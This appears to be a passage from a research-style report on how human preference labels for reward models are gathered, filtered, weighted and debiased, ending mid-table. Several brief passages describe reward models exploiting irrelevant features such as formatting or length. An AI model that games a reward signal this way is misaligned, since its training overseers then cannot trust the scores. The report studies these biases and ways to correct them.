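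Training results are mixed too. Nvidia started with a Llama model whose answers averaged 1,729 characters. Direct Preference Optimization on the HelpSteer2-Preference labels shortened them to 1,502, while PPO with a reward model trained partly on the same labels lengthened them to 1,843. None of the HelpSteer papers reports a proper test of the rule that the shorter answer wins ties, which would randomly assign annotators to guidelines with and without the rule and compare how often each group chose the longer answer.

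### Keeping the three labels that agree most

When an item has more than three labels, Nvidia keeps the three that are closest together. This raises measured agreement even if the labels are meaningless. If five people toss coins to choose between two responses, at least three of them must choose the same one, so the three closest labels always agree perfectly.

The rule also discards real dissent. If 60% of annotators prefer response A, a majority will prefer A in 68% of groups of five. A dataset that keeps only the three closest labels from each group would show 68% support for A, and every group would look unanimous.

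Nvidia's scale runs from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero. Suppose five annotators give −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2. The rule keeps the closest three, 1, 2 and 2, and records a 2, meaning Response 2 is better. It discards the labels of the two people who clearly preferred Response 1. All five labels average 0.2, which rounds to zero, and Nvidia excludes pairs with an overall score of zero from reward-model training. The rule can therefore give a clear winner to a pair that would otherwise have been too disputed to use.

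In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.489 for the raw labels. It rose to 0.843 after Nvidia kept the three closest labels for each pair and dropped pairs where those three differed by more than two points. It rose to 0.878 after Nvidia also dropped pairs with a score of zero. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 0.39, which included the disputed pairs, is closer to the raw figure.

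Nvidia defends the filtering with an experiment. A reward model trained on the filtered labels scored 93.7% on the benchmark RewardBench. Adding back the pairs with a wide spread lowered the score to 92.7%, and then using every label instead of the closest three lowered it to 92.3%. Dropping disputed pairs therefore accounts for most of the gain. Keeping only the closest three labels added 0.4 points, or about 12 of RewardBench's 2,985 comparisons, which could easily be chance.

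RewardBench is also a poor test of whether dissenting labels are worth keeping. It treats one response in every pair as correct, so a model loses no points for ignoring a large minority's preferences. By the time of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Nvidia had stopped using the benchmark, partly because reward models could exploit irrelevant differences, such as how a mathematical answer was formatted.

Discarding outliers makes sense when annotators are applying a developer's standard and someone has misread it. It makes less sense for "a matter of personal preference", which Nvidia's guidelines give as one reason to mark a response as slightly better. Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out annotators they considered inconsistent also moved average harm ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. As with their 18.6% figure, this doesn't show that the discarded ratings were worse. A developer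 could keep every label and record why it excluded any, so others could check how much the filter changed the results.

### Help with checking answers

Better priorities don't help annotators who never notice an error. Suppose 40% of annotators choose the wrong moon answer without checking, while the other 60% check and choose the correct one 70% of the time. The correct answer gets 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, of the labels. If a new guideline persuaded everyone who checks to choose the correct answer, its share would rise to 60%. Halving the number who skip the check, under the old guideline, would raise it to 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. Doing both would raise it to 80%.

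The most useful controlled comparison of ways to help annotators comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company Skywork AI. The same people labeled three similar sets of response pairs, each under different conditions. The researchers then trained a reward model on each set and compared its average benchmark score with the starting model's.

| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
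|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on what a good answer needed | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict checking procedure | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Annotators following the full procedure had to use a search engine for factual questions and have a language model run any code. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. The three sets of pairs weren't identical, and reward models trained on them before the experiment differed by up to 0.6 points. The choice of pairs could therefore explain most of the 0.7-point gain from the notes, but probably not most of the further 2.1 points from the full procedure. It is unclear how much search, AI assistants and the stricter rules each contributed to those 2.1 points. The experiment measured reward models'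 benchmark scores rather than how many labels were correct.

Nvidia took a different approach for HelpSteer3-Preference, encouraging annotators to search the web but forbidding AI tools. One argument for this is that people may accept whatever an AI assistant tells them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind by giving people an AI assistant for checking facts in AI-written text. The assistant made them more accurate overall, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They judged better when to trust it if it showed only search results and evidence.

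An annotator's attitude to AI may also affect the labels. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected labels suggested by an AI system. Those with a more favourable view of AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected, and annotators in general tended slightly to report fewer errors, which saved them work. The comparison by attitude covers fewer than half of the annotators, because the rest didn't answer the survey about attitudes.

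Given these results, AI-written critiques are a risky way to help annotators. A critique that points to a specific error could save an annotator several minutes, but a persuasive critique of a correct answer could mislead them. Neither DeepMind's study nor the one on suggested labels collected preference labels, and Skywork's notes described what a good answer should contain rather than criticizing the answers. For now, the safest design is probably to show annotators the disputed claim beside a relevant source passage and let them judge it themselves.

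### Separate ratings, more time and plain text

Asking about correctness separately forces annotators to consider it. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores reflected errors more closely when annotators checked for errors first, but a confident tone may sway that check too. In HelpSteer2, ratings of correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94, so the separate rating added little information. Helpfulness may have depended mostly on accuracy, or annotators may have formed one impression and used it for both ratings. Planting known errors in some responses would help distinguish these explanations.

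Separate ratings can't fully replace a direct comparison. In 45.5% of the pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one response. A reward model trained further on direct preferences scored 93.7% on RewardBench, compared with 92.9% for one trained on preferences that Nvidia inferred from the ratings. The difference is small, but the prompts and responses were largely the same.

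Requiring annotators to write reasons makes it harder for them to click at random and gives reviewers something to check. CH-Wang and colleagues found that marking passages and giving reasons added only 36 seconds. But Nvidia did not test whether writing reasons changed people's choices, and the reasons were of no direct use in training. A model trained to write a reason before its verdict scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while one trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0%.

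More time should help annotators who want to check an answer but have to hurry. But there seems to be no controlled comparison of preference labels made under different time limits, and annotators paid by the task might finish early anyway. A developer could cheaply test whether more time helps by giving some annotators twice as long at the same hourly pay and counting how many planted errors each group caught. Nvidia reduced the work instead, giving HelpSteer2 annotators two responses per prompt rather than the four used in the first HelpSteer dataset.

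The order of the responses can also affect the labels. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second response won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Annotators may have favoured the response they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Shuffling the order for each annotator costs nothing and would stop either from biasing the labels.

Showing answers as plain text removes the visual appeal of headings and bold type. SciArena does this and found a relatively small preference for longer answers, but it differs from other voting sites in too many ways to attribute that result to plain text. Nvidia displayed the formatting because a table or numbered list can make an answer easier to use. Plain text would hide that benefit, and leaving in the raw formatting symbols could make a well-organized answer look worse than it is. A fair test would randomly assign annotators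 to see formatted or plain-text answers, then compare their choices and the number of factual errors they noticed.

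## Choosing annotators

A developer can also change the labels by changing who gives them. It can test applicants, drop people who aren't paying attention, require a qualification, or set quotas so that the annotators resemble a population. A developer often can't get both the better judgment that tests and qualifications are meant to secure and a pool that resembles the users.

### Testing applicants against the developer's labels

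OpenAI screened the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data in four ways. Its researchers marked prompts and responses for sensitive content, such as sexual, violent or political material, and checked how often each applicant flagged the same items. They had applicants rank several responses to the same prompt and compared these rankings with their own. They also graded applicants' own answers to delicate prompts on a scale from 1 to 7. Finally, they asked applicants to name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it used this question instead to assemble a team that covered many groups.

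OpenAI set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and on rankings, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. It made the final choice by judgment.

A pass mark of 75% is demanding, because researchers in OpenAI's earlier project on summaries agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. An applicant could judge just like a researcher and still fail. Luck also matters if the test is short. On a test of 20 comparisons with a pass mark of 15, someone who agrees with the researchers 70% of the time in the long run passes 42% of the time, and someone who agrees 80% of the time fails 20% of the time. With 100 comparisons and the same 75% pass mark, these error rates fall to about 16% and 9%.

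Screening may not have made InstructGPT's labels more consistent. A separate group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other somewhat more often than the screened group did. This doesn't show that the test did harm, because the two groups may have judged different material. The test was also meant to find people who agreed with the researchers, and those people may not be the ones who agree most with each other.

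### Attention checks

An attention check is an item that tells the annotator which label to choose. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), which had people label posts about well-being, put three checks among every 30 posts and discarded the work of anyone who failed two. This catches people who read almost nothing, but someone who reads only half of the posts has at least a 50% chance of passing.

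In the Community Alignment project, Zhang and colleagues made 9.4% of the training tasks attention tests. A queue of tasks moved on to real data collection only after its annotators had together passed 85% of its tests. A careless annotator could still get through if the others in the queue were careful, so during data collection the researchers asked for written reasons for 28% of choices. They removed people who repeatedly gave poor reasons or seemed to use AI to write them.

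Passing an attention check shows that someone is reading, but not that they judge well. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of German TikTok comments, the researchers dropped an applicant who passed the checks but barely agreed with the others on one of the two questions, with an average kappa of 0.13.

Attention checks can favour people who use chatbots. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers spent almost £800 on crowdworkers' judgments of summaries. Only 24% of the crowdworkers passed a check designed to be simple, while the language models Gemma 3 and o3-mini both passed. If 10% of the crowdworkers had given the whole task to one of these models, that group would have made up about 42% of those who passed.

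Developers therefore need separate safeguards against AI use. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* prohibited it, blocked AI agents that operate a browser, and flagged participants who selected and copied text. Screening flagged 38% of the people who started the study. Some people select text to keep their place, so a copying flag alone is weak evidence of AI use.

### Qualifications by field or language

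For HelpSteer3-Preference, Nvidia's vendors recruited more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions and divided them into four pools. The table shows each pool's requirements, where most of its members lived, and how a reward model trained only on its labels scored on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which one response in each pair is known to be better. The last two columns give scores for pairs in which the better response is plainer than the other and for pairs in which it is longer or more heavily formatted.

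| Pool | Requirement | Most common locations | Accuracy, better response plainer | Accuracy, better response more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | No specialist requirement | US 57%, UK 17%, Canada 11% | 67.5% | 90.4% |
| Science and mathematics | Relevant degree | US 59%, UK 17%, Canada 10% | 70.1% | 90.6% |
| Code | Software engineering work | US 25%, India 20%, Egypt 15% | 52.2% | 94.0% |
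| Multilingual | Fluency in the language | China 13%, South Korea 7%, Taiwan 6% | 80.0% | 86.5% |

Requiring a degree barely changed where the annotators lived, but requiring software experience changed it a lot. This shift may not affect judgments of whether a program works, but it could affect judgments of how much explanation should come with the program, if programmers in different countries have different habits.

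The reward model trained on software engineers' labels was the most easily influenced by style. Its accuracy was little better than chance when the better response was the plainer one. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because the guidelines told code annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. Only correctness counts in the benchmark's coding problems.

The reward model trained on the engineers' labels scored 54.8% on the coding part of another benchmark, JudgeBench, while the one trained on the science and mathematics labels scored 66.7%. That part has only 42 pairs, so the difference is five pairs.

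These results suggest that hiring annotators with a professional qualification won't make a reward model focus on correctness if the guidelines also reward presentation. They don't show that engineers are poor judges of code, because each pool judged different prompts and the multilingual pool also worked for a different vendor. A fair test would give the same pairs and instructions to people with and without the qualification.

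### Quotas

In quota sampling, the developer decides whose preferences matter, such as adults in one country, and chooses characteristics that might affect those preferences, such as age, sex, education and region. It then looks up each category's share of the population, gives it the same share of places in the annotator pool, and recruits until every category is full. If 21% of adults are over 65, a pool of 1,000 has 210 places for them.

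Matching every combination of characteristics quickly becomes impractical. Two sexes, five age bands, four levels of education and six regions make 240 combinations, so a pool of 1,000 would average about four people for each. Developers can instead match each characteristic separately. The pool then has the right number of women and of older people, but may have too few older women.

Small groups also need more annotators than their share of the population suggests. In a proportional sample of 1,000 annotators, a group that makes up 5% of the population gets 50 places. If its members are evenly split on a question, the measured share on either side has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. To measure the group's preferences more precisely, the developer has to recruit more of its members and then give each of their labels less weight, so that the group isn't overrepresented in the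 overall results.

A quota of people isn't a quota of labels either, so the developer also has to limit how many labels each person gives.

Developers fill a quota with whoever signs up first, so even a full quota is not a random sample. People over 65 who do paid tasks online are probably more comfortable with computers than most people their age, and they may want different things from a chatbot. An age quota can't correct this, but adding one for computer use might help.

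### Researchers as voters

Anyone can vote on Arena, but SciArena, the voting site for questions about scientific literature, chose its first voters much more strictly. Zhao and colleagues began with 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and some experience with AI literature tools, and gave them an hour of training. The site is now open to the public, and a vote counts if the voter accepts the terms and passes automatic checks for unusual behaviour.

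SciArena's length coefficient of 0.141 is well below the 0.25 to 0.33 on other voting sites. Using researchers as voters may not be the only reason, because SciArena also removes formatting, gives both models the same papers, and receives questions that often need a long answer. About a third of the questions are requests to explain a concept, and a quarter are about the state of the art.

The gap could also arise because the coefficients are per standard deviation of length, not per word. If a standard deviation were 250 words on Chatbot Arena, the coefficient of 0.25 would equal 0.001 per word. If answers on SciArena varied less in length, with a standard deviation of 141 words, voters with the same taste for each extra word would produce a coefficient of 0.141.

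Citations provide better evidence that SciArena's voters differ from Search Arena's. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to check whether citations on SciArena supported the answers. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, and irrelevant or contradictory ones had a coefficient of −0.154. On Search Arena, irrelevant citations had a positive coefficient of 0.27. A difference in how much the answers vary could shrink a coefficient but not make it negative. Still, Search Arena's chatbots cite web pages, while SciArena's cite papers that a researcher may already know, so the sources may account for some of the difference.

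The researchers were also unusually consistent. When a second researcher from a similar field judged the same answers, the two agreed 82% of the time. Researchers who judged the same answers again at least two weeks later made the same choice 94% of the time. Three members of the SciArena team reviewed a sample of the public votes. Of the 133 votes they could assess, they considered 9% wrong and another 17% debatable. They may have been more lenient reviewing votes already cast than if they had judged the answers first.

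MultiPref is a cleaner test than SciArena of how annotator selection affects labels. Its experts and crowdworkers differed only modestly in their preference for wordy answers, so SciArena's choice of researchers as annotators is less likely to explain all of its low length coefficient.

### Recognising a comforting reply

Training can also affect how people judge emotional support. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared three communication experts with crowdworkers on 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. Both groups rated qualities such as whether the reply validated the person's feelings or dismissed them. Agreement, measured by median weighted kappa, was 0.58 among the experts and 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers.

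In one set of 50 conversations, people offered support to someone with a problem at work. In 48% of the conversations, at least one crowdworker described a reply as validating or understanding when the experts found it dismissive. No two experts disagreed in this way. One reply included the words "we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated a personal difficulty as something everyone has. Of four crowdworkers, one agreed, and the others called it validating, understanding or an invitation to say more.

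The 48% is the share of conversations in which at least one crowdworker disagreed with the experts, so individual crowdworkers may have disagreed much less often. Between two and 11 of them rated each conversation, and more raters make at least one disagreement likelier. If three crowdworkers rated each conversation independently and each had a 20% chance of disagreeing, the figure would be about 49%. The experts also co-wrote the study, and one had trained with another, so they may have agreed with each other partly because they shared an approach.

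More importantly, the experts were no better at predicting how the replies made people feel. In another set of conversations, the people who had asked for support rated the replies themselves. On the six qualities that could be compared, their ratings had a median kappa of 0.33 with crowdworkers' and only 0.11 with experts'. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers and support-seekers may both have rated generously out of politeness, which would inflate their agreement. But a developer that wants users to feel understood can't assume that the experts' labels are the right ones.

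The annotators in this study rated replies written by people. The gap might be smaller or larger in preference labels, where annotators choose between two chatbot answers.

### When experts disagree

Experts don't always agree as well as SciArena's researchers did. Jha found that the two experts on each MultiPref item disagreed half the time. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate the mental health advice in 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session practising and discussing the scales. Agreement was still poor, with an intraclass correlation of 0.27 across all the ratings. Only about a quarter of the variation reflected differences between the replies, and the rest came from the psychiatrists and from measurement error.

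The annotators disagreed most about replies involving hallucinations or suicidal thoughts and least about those involving attention-deficit disorder. The difference was modest. On a five-point scale, ratings differed from the group's mean by an average of 0.60 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for attention-deficit disorder.

Part of this disagreement would disappear if the psychiatrists compared replies directly instead of rating each one. One psychiatrist's ratings averaged 4.19 and another's 3.64, but a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same reply. Other disagreements were about what a good reply should contain. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies 2 out of 5 for setting boundaries, because they rarely included a reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim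 to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that may match no expert's view. They attribute the disagreement to a conflict of values that better measurement can't remove. That seems right for the psychiatrists, but a developer can decide whether replies need a reminder without waiting for them to agree, and put the rule in its guidelines. Deciding how much risk to accept with a suicidal user is harder.

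Experts may also be unable to explain their own standards. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) had nine experts score business proposals, then tried to make a small Llama model reproduce each expert's scores. Giving the model an expert's stated criteria as well as their background made it less accurate for seven of the nine, by up to 13 percentage points. The experts described their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalising.

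When experts scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. The reported percentages (37.5, 25 and 37.5) would fit a sample as small as eight scores, so the rate is very uncertain. Lin and colleagues also counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly. A model that always scored one point too high would get every prediction wrong, even though it ranked the proposals just as the expert did. The results are a reason to doubt that experts can write down everything they know, but they don't show that a reward model couldn't learn which proposals an expert prefers.

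### Correctness and representation

Screening annotators for agreement with the developer can change whose tastes the labels reflect, even if the developer doesn't intend to exclude anyone. Suppose half of the applicants belong to group A, whose members agree with the developer 80% of the time, and half belong to group B, whose members agree 65% of the time because their tastes differ. On a test of 20 comparisons with a pass mark of 15, about 80% of group A and 25% of group B pass, so group A supplies 77% of the annotators. If 70% of group A and 30% of group B prefer response X, support for X rises from 50% among the applicants to 61% among the annotators.

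A test that used only questions with checkable answers would avoid this if both groups were equally likely to know the answers, but often they won't be. For instance, a degree requirement favours groups with more access to university, and their preferences on other matters may also differ.

Whether the gain in correctness is worth the loss of representation depends on what people ask. Let $f$ be the share of comparisons that depend on facts, and assume that the rest depend on taste or values. On factual comparisons, a majority of experts picks the wrong response with probability $e_x$, and a majority of the public does so with probability $e_p$. On the other comparisons, the experts' majority differs from the public's with probability $d$. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, experts are the better choice overall when

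$$f\,(e_p - e_x) > (1-f)\,d$$

If $e_x$ is 5%, $e_p$ is 25% and $d$ is 10%, experts are better when more than a third of the comparisons are factual. When half are factual, experts choose the wrong winner 7.5% of the time and a representative sample of the public 12.5%. Sending factual comparisons to experts and the rest to the public lowers the error rate to 2.5%, or to 4% if 10% of comparisons go to the wrong group. These rates are illustrative, but dividing the work remains better than using either group for everything unless the sorting is very poor.

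| Request | Who should judge the answers | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What dose of a medicine is safe for a child? | Pharmacists or doctors | There is a right answer, and a mistake could cause harm |
| Is there a gap in this proof? | Mathematicians | Few other people can check it |
| Write a toast for my sister's wedding | A representative sample of users | The answer depends on taste |
| Is it acceptable to smack a child? | A representative sample, with the split recorded | People's values differ |
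| Explain my diagnosis in simple terms | Doctors for accuracy, then patients for clarity | A correct explanation may still be hard to follow |

Many requests need both experts and representative annotators. For a medical explanation, doctors could first reject any answer with a medical error, and a representative group of patients could then choose among the rest. Because experts' time costs more, it also makes sense to have them check each answer once and leave the repeated comparisons to patients.

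Deciding who should judge replies to someone in distress is harder. An expert may notice that a reply could increase the risk of suicide, while the recipient knows better whether it was comforting. A developer could let clinicians reject dangerous replies and ask people who have sought similar help to compare the rest. The psychiatrists' disagreements suggest that the clinicians would need to come from more than one school of thought, and that the developer would still have to decide how many objections should disqualify a reply.

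## Correcting for bias after the labels are collected

A developer that can't afford new labels can still correct for some faults in the old ones. It can drop labels that look wrong, give some annotators' labels more weight, remove the effect of length from the reward model's scores, or penalise long answers while training the policy. These corrections add little new information about what people want, so each depends on an assumption about which part of the labels is bias.

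### Removing labels that look wrong

The simplest check compares each label with a reward model's scores for the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$:

$$\text{gap} = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

A negative gap means the reward model would have picked the other response. The annotator may have made a mistake or had unusual tastes, or the reward model may be wrong.

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four public datasets, which include both human and AI labels. Yeh and Li trained a Llama 3 8B model on each cleaned dataset with Direct Preference Optimization and had a separate reward model score its responses. Cleaning lowered the average score in 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset. Only one method raised the score on all four datasets. It removed every label that more than half of six public reward models disagreed with. The table compares removing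 those labels with reversing them.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Labels removed | Labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

The scoring probably favours this method, because reward models chose the labels and another reward model judged the result. When GPT-4o compared the responses with those of a model trained on the uncleaned data, the method had the highest rate of wins and ties only on HelpSteer2. On HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, a method that ignores the labels and keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags did best.

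Voting also can't correct a bias that the voters share. If most of the six reward models give longer answers higher scores, they will outvote an annotator who had good reason to prefer a short one.

### Influence functions

Another approach is to estimate how much each label helps or harms the reward model on a small set of trusted comparisons. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, calculate the influence of label $i$ as

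$$I_i = -\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the reward model's loss on label $i$, and $L_{\text{val}}$ is its loss on the trusted set. Each gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of parameter change that raises that loss fastest. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which determines how far the parameters move when one label gets more weight. A positive $I_i$ means giving label $i$ more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted set.

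Suppose the reward model has only one parameter, the weight on response length. A label that prefers the longer response pushes that weight up. If the shorter response wins in every trusted pair, the trusted set pushes the weight down. The label then gets a positive influence score, and the developer can remove it or have someone check it.

To test the method, Min and colleagues took 15,000 labels from HH-RLHF and reversed 6.56% of them to favour longer responses. Their trusted set had 2,629 pairs in which the winner was both helpful and short. A reversed label had a higher influence score than an untouched one 80% of the time. In a similar test with labels reversed to favour sycophantic responses, the figure was 71%. For simpler statistical detectors, it was about 60%.

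An 80% success rate on such pairs still produces many false alarms, because most labels were not reversed. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that catches half of the reversed labels also flags about 12% of the others. The researchers would have reversed fewer than a quarter of the flagged labels, though some of the rest would be real annotator mistakes.

The more useful test used the original labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most harmful-looking labels to be wrong, 38 to be right and 15 to be ties. In a random 100, they judged 13 wrong, 69 right and 18 ties. Reversing all the flagged labels would therefore correct 47 errors but introduce 38 new ones, while removing them would eliminate the 47 errors but lose 38 correct labels. Having people review the flagged labels again seems better than either, since they would find more than three times as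 many errors as in a random sample of the same size.

A trusted set of about 50 pairs was enough, but the pairs had to resemble the training data. With trusted pairs from HelpSteer2, the 80% fell to 62%. The trusted set also determines what counts as bias. If short answers always win in that set, a label that prefers a long answer will look suspect even if the question needed one. Min and colleagues report that reversing flagged labels improved the reward model's accuracy on the trusted sets, which is expected because the labels were flagged for conflicting with those sets. They didn't train a policy on the corrected labels.

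### Weighting annotators to match a population

If one group supplied too many of the labels, the developer can count each of its labels less. As before, let $w_g$ be group $g$'s share of the labels and $v_g$ its share of the target population. Each of its labels gets a weight $a_g$, and the reward model minimises the weighted loss:

$$a_g = \frac{v_g}{w_g}, \qquad L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{g(i)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

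where $g(i)$ is the group of the annotator who gave label $i$.

In the earlier example, group A supplied 80% of the labels but made up 30% of the population, and response X appealed to 70% of group A and 30% of group B. Each label from A gets a weight of 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and each label from B gets 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. These weights lower support for X from 62% to 42%, which matches the population (0.8 × 0.375 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 3.5 × 0.3 = 0.42).

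The weights make the result less precise, because a few people's labels now count for a lot. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted labels that would be as informative is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_{g(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i a_{g(i)}^2}$$

The table applies it to 1,000 independent labels, with group B still making up 70% of the population.

| Labels from group B | Weight of each | Effective number of labels | Standard error of support for X |
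|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| 200 | 3.5 | 390 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 35 | 41 | 7.2 points |
| 0 | Undefined | None for group B | Cannot be estimated |

With 20 labels from group B, changing one label moves the estimate by 3.5 points. With no labels from group B, the estimate stays at group A's 70% whatever weights the developer uses.

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested weighting on labels of whether tweets were offensive. They simulated a population with equal numbers of people who took offence more easily and less easily, then gave each tweet six labels from the less easily offended group and three from the other. The weights that restore the balance are 0.75 and 1.5. Because the second is twice the first, duplicating the three labels has the same effect. A classifier trained on the adjusted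 labels predicted the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on a representative pool. Without the adjustment, its predictions got worse as the difference between the groups increased.

Accuracy on the yes-or-no question barely changed, but the predicted shares matter more for preference labels, because training can enlarge small errors in those shares. The simulation also favoured weighting, since annotators differed only because of their group and the researchers knew everyone's group. Even so, for hate speech, which was much rarer in the labels, weighting helped only on the most disputed tweets.

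In practice, weighting corrects only for traits that the developer has recorded, and only if those traits affect the labels. Like quotas, it also works only if the members of a group who gave labels resemble those who didn't.

Recruiting enough people from each group beforehand avoids the extreme weights. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, did this at Prolific, where they had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 chatbots. They recruited for 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or politics, collected at least 1,848 comparisons for each, and then adjusted the results to census data. Their version of the Bradley–Terry model allows for ties and gives chatbot $m$ a strength that depends on who is judging:

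$$s_m = \theta_m + u_{m,\text{age}} + u_{m,\text{ethnicity}} + u_{m,\text{politics}}$$

The adjustments $u$ start close to zero and move away from it only as far as the data justify. This technique, called partial pooling, keeps a small group's estimate from varying widely, but it can also make the group look more like everyone else than it is. With no data from a group, the model's estimate of its members' tastes would just be the average.

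Rankings varied most with age. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over, and in the UK it fell from second to tenth. A sum of the three adjustments can't represent a preference found only in a combination of groups, such as young conservatives.

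### Taking length out of the reward model

Reweighting people doesn't remove a preference that every group shares, such as a taste for length. A standard reward model trained on Skywork's preference data gave scores that had a correlation of 0.533 with length, according to *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025). The simplest correction measures how much the score rises with length, on average, and subtracts that amount:

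$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g\cdot \text{len}(y)$$

where $g$ is the slope of a straight line fitted to scores and lengths. Because people's preference for length levels off, a curve may fit better. *CoLD* (2025) describes one such method, locally weighted regression, which estimates the effect at each length mainly from responses of similar length.

*ODIN* (2024) instead separates length from quality while training the reward model. The model produces two scores, and training fits their sum to the labels:

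$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + r_L(x,y), \qquad \text{corr}(r_Q, \text{len}) \approx 0$$

A second loss term pushes the correlation between $r_L$ and length up and the correlation between $r_Q$ and length towards zero. The developer then discards $r_L$ and trains the policy on $r_Q$ alone.

Averaging several reward models is less effective against length bias because the models often make the same systematic errors, as *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes in its review of these methods.

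Removing all of length's effect is a mistake if some questions need long answers. A later method keeps the length score but multiplies it by a weight $\alpha(x)$ that depends on the prompt, so the reward becomes $r_Q + \alpha(x)\,r_L$. Lamparth and colleagues cite a comparison in which GPT-4o judged policies trained with three of these corrections against an ordinary RLHF policy. The policy with the adjustable weight won 37% to 28%, and the rest were ties. The *ODIN* policy lost 28% to 31%. Length balancing, which Singhal and colleagues had tried, lost 25% to 45%, and its answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 before RLHF. The comparison may be unfair to *ODIN*, because its original evaluation compared answers of equal length and found an advantage.

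A correction can also remove the overall correlation between length and reward while adding a length bias among answers to the same question. Suppose a reward model gives answers to quick questions, which run to about 100 tokens, a score of 1, and gives essays, which run to about 500 tokens, a score of 5. Length makes no difference among answers to the same question, but a line fitted to all the answers still rises by about 0.01 per token. Subtracting that trend takes a point off a 600-token essay relative to a 500-token one, which introduces a bias toward short essays that the reward model did not have before.

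Lamparth and colleagues found something similar when they applied a published correction, based on locally weighted regression, to the five reward models whose length correlations they had measured. The correction cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across all AlpacaEval prompts together, but raised it slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, among responses to the same prompt. The same-prompt figure is the relevant one because training compares responses to the same prompt.

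Each reward model selected its highest-scoring response out of 64 for each prompt, and the selections made after correction beat those made before it between 48.2% and 51.2% of the time. For one reward model, the correction also lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 71.5% to 67.9%. A different correction, which removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activations, did better for four reward models, with win rates of 51.5–54.4%, but worse for the fifth, at 46.2%. Some of the same researchers had developed this second method.

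### Penalising length during training

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and charge the policy for every token. Lamparth and colleagues used the reward

$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tok}}(y)}{100}$$

where $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $n_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda$ at 8, a response that is 100 tokens longer has to score 8 points higher to break even.

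They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, which rewards a response for scoring higher than other responses to the same prompt. They set $\lambda$ to 0 (the penalty-free training described earlier), 4 and 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds. They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options. For each trivia answer, the model also stated how likely the answer was to be right.

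| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
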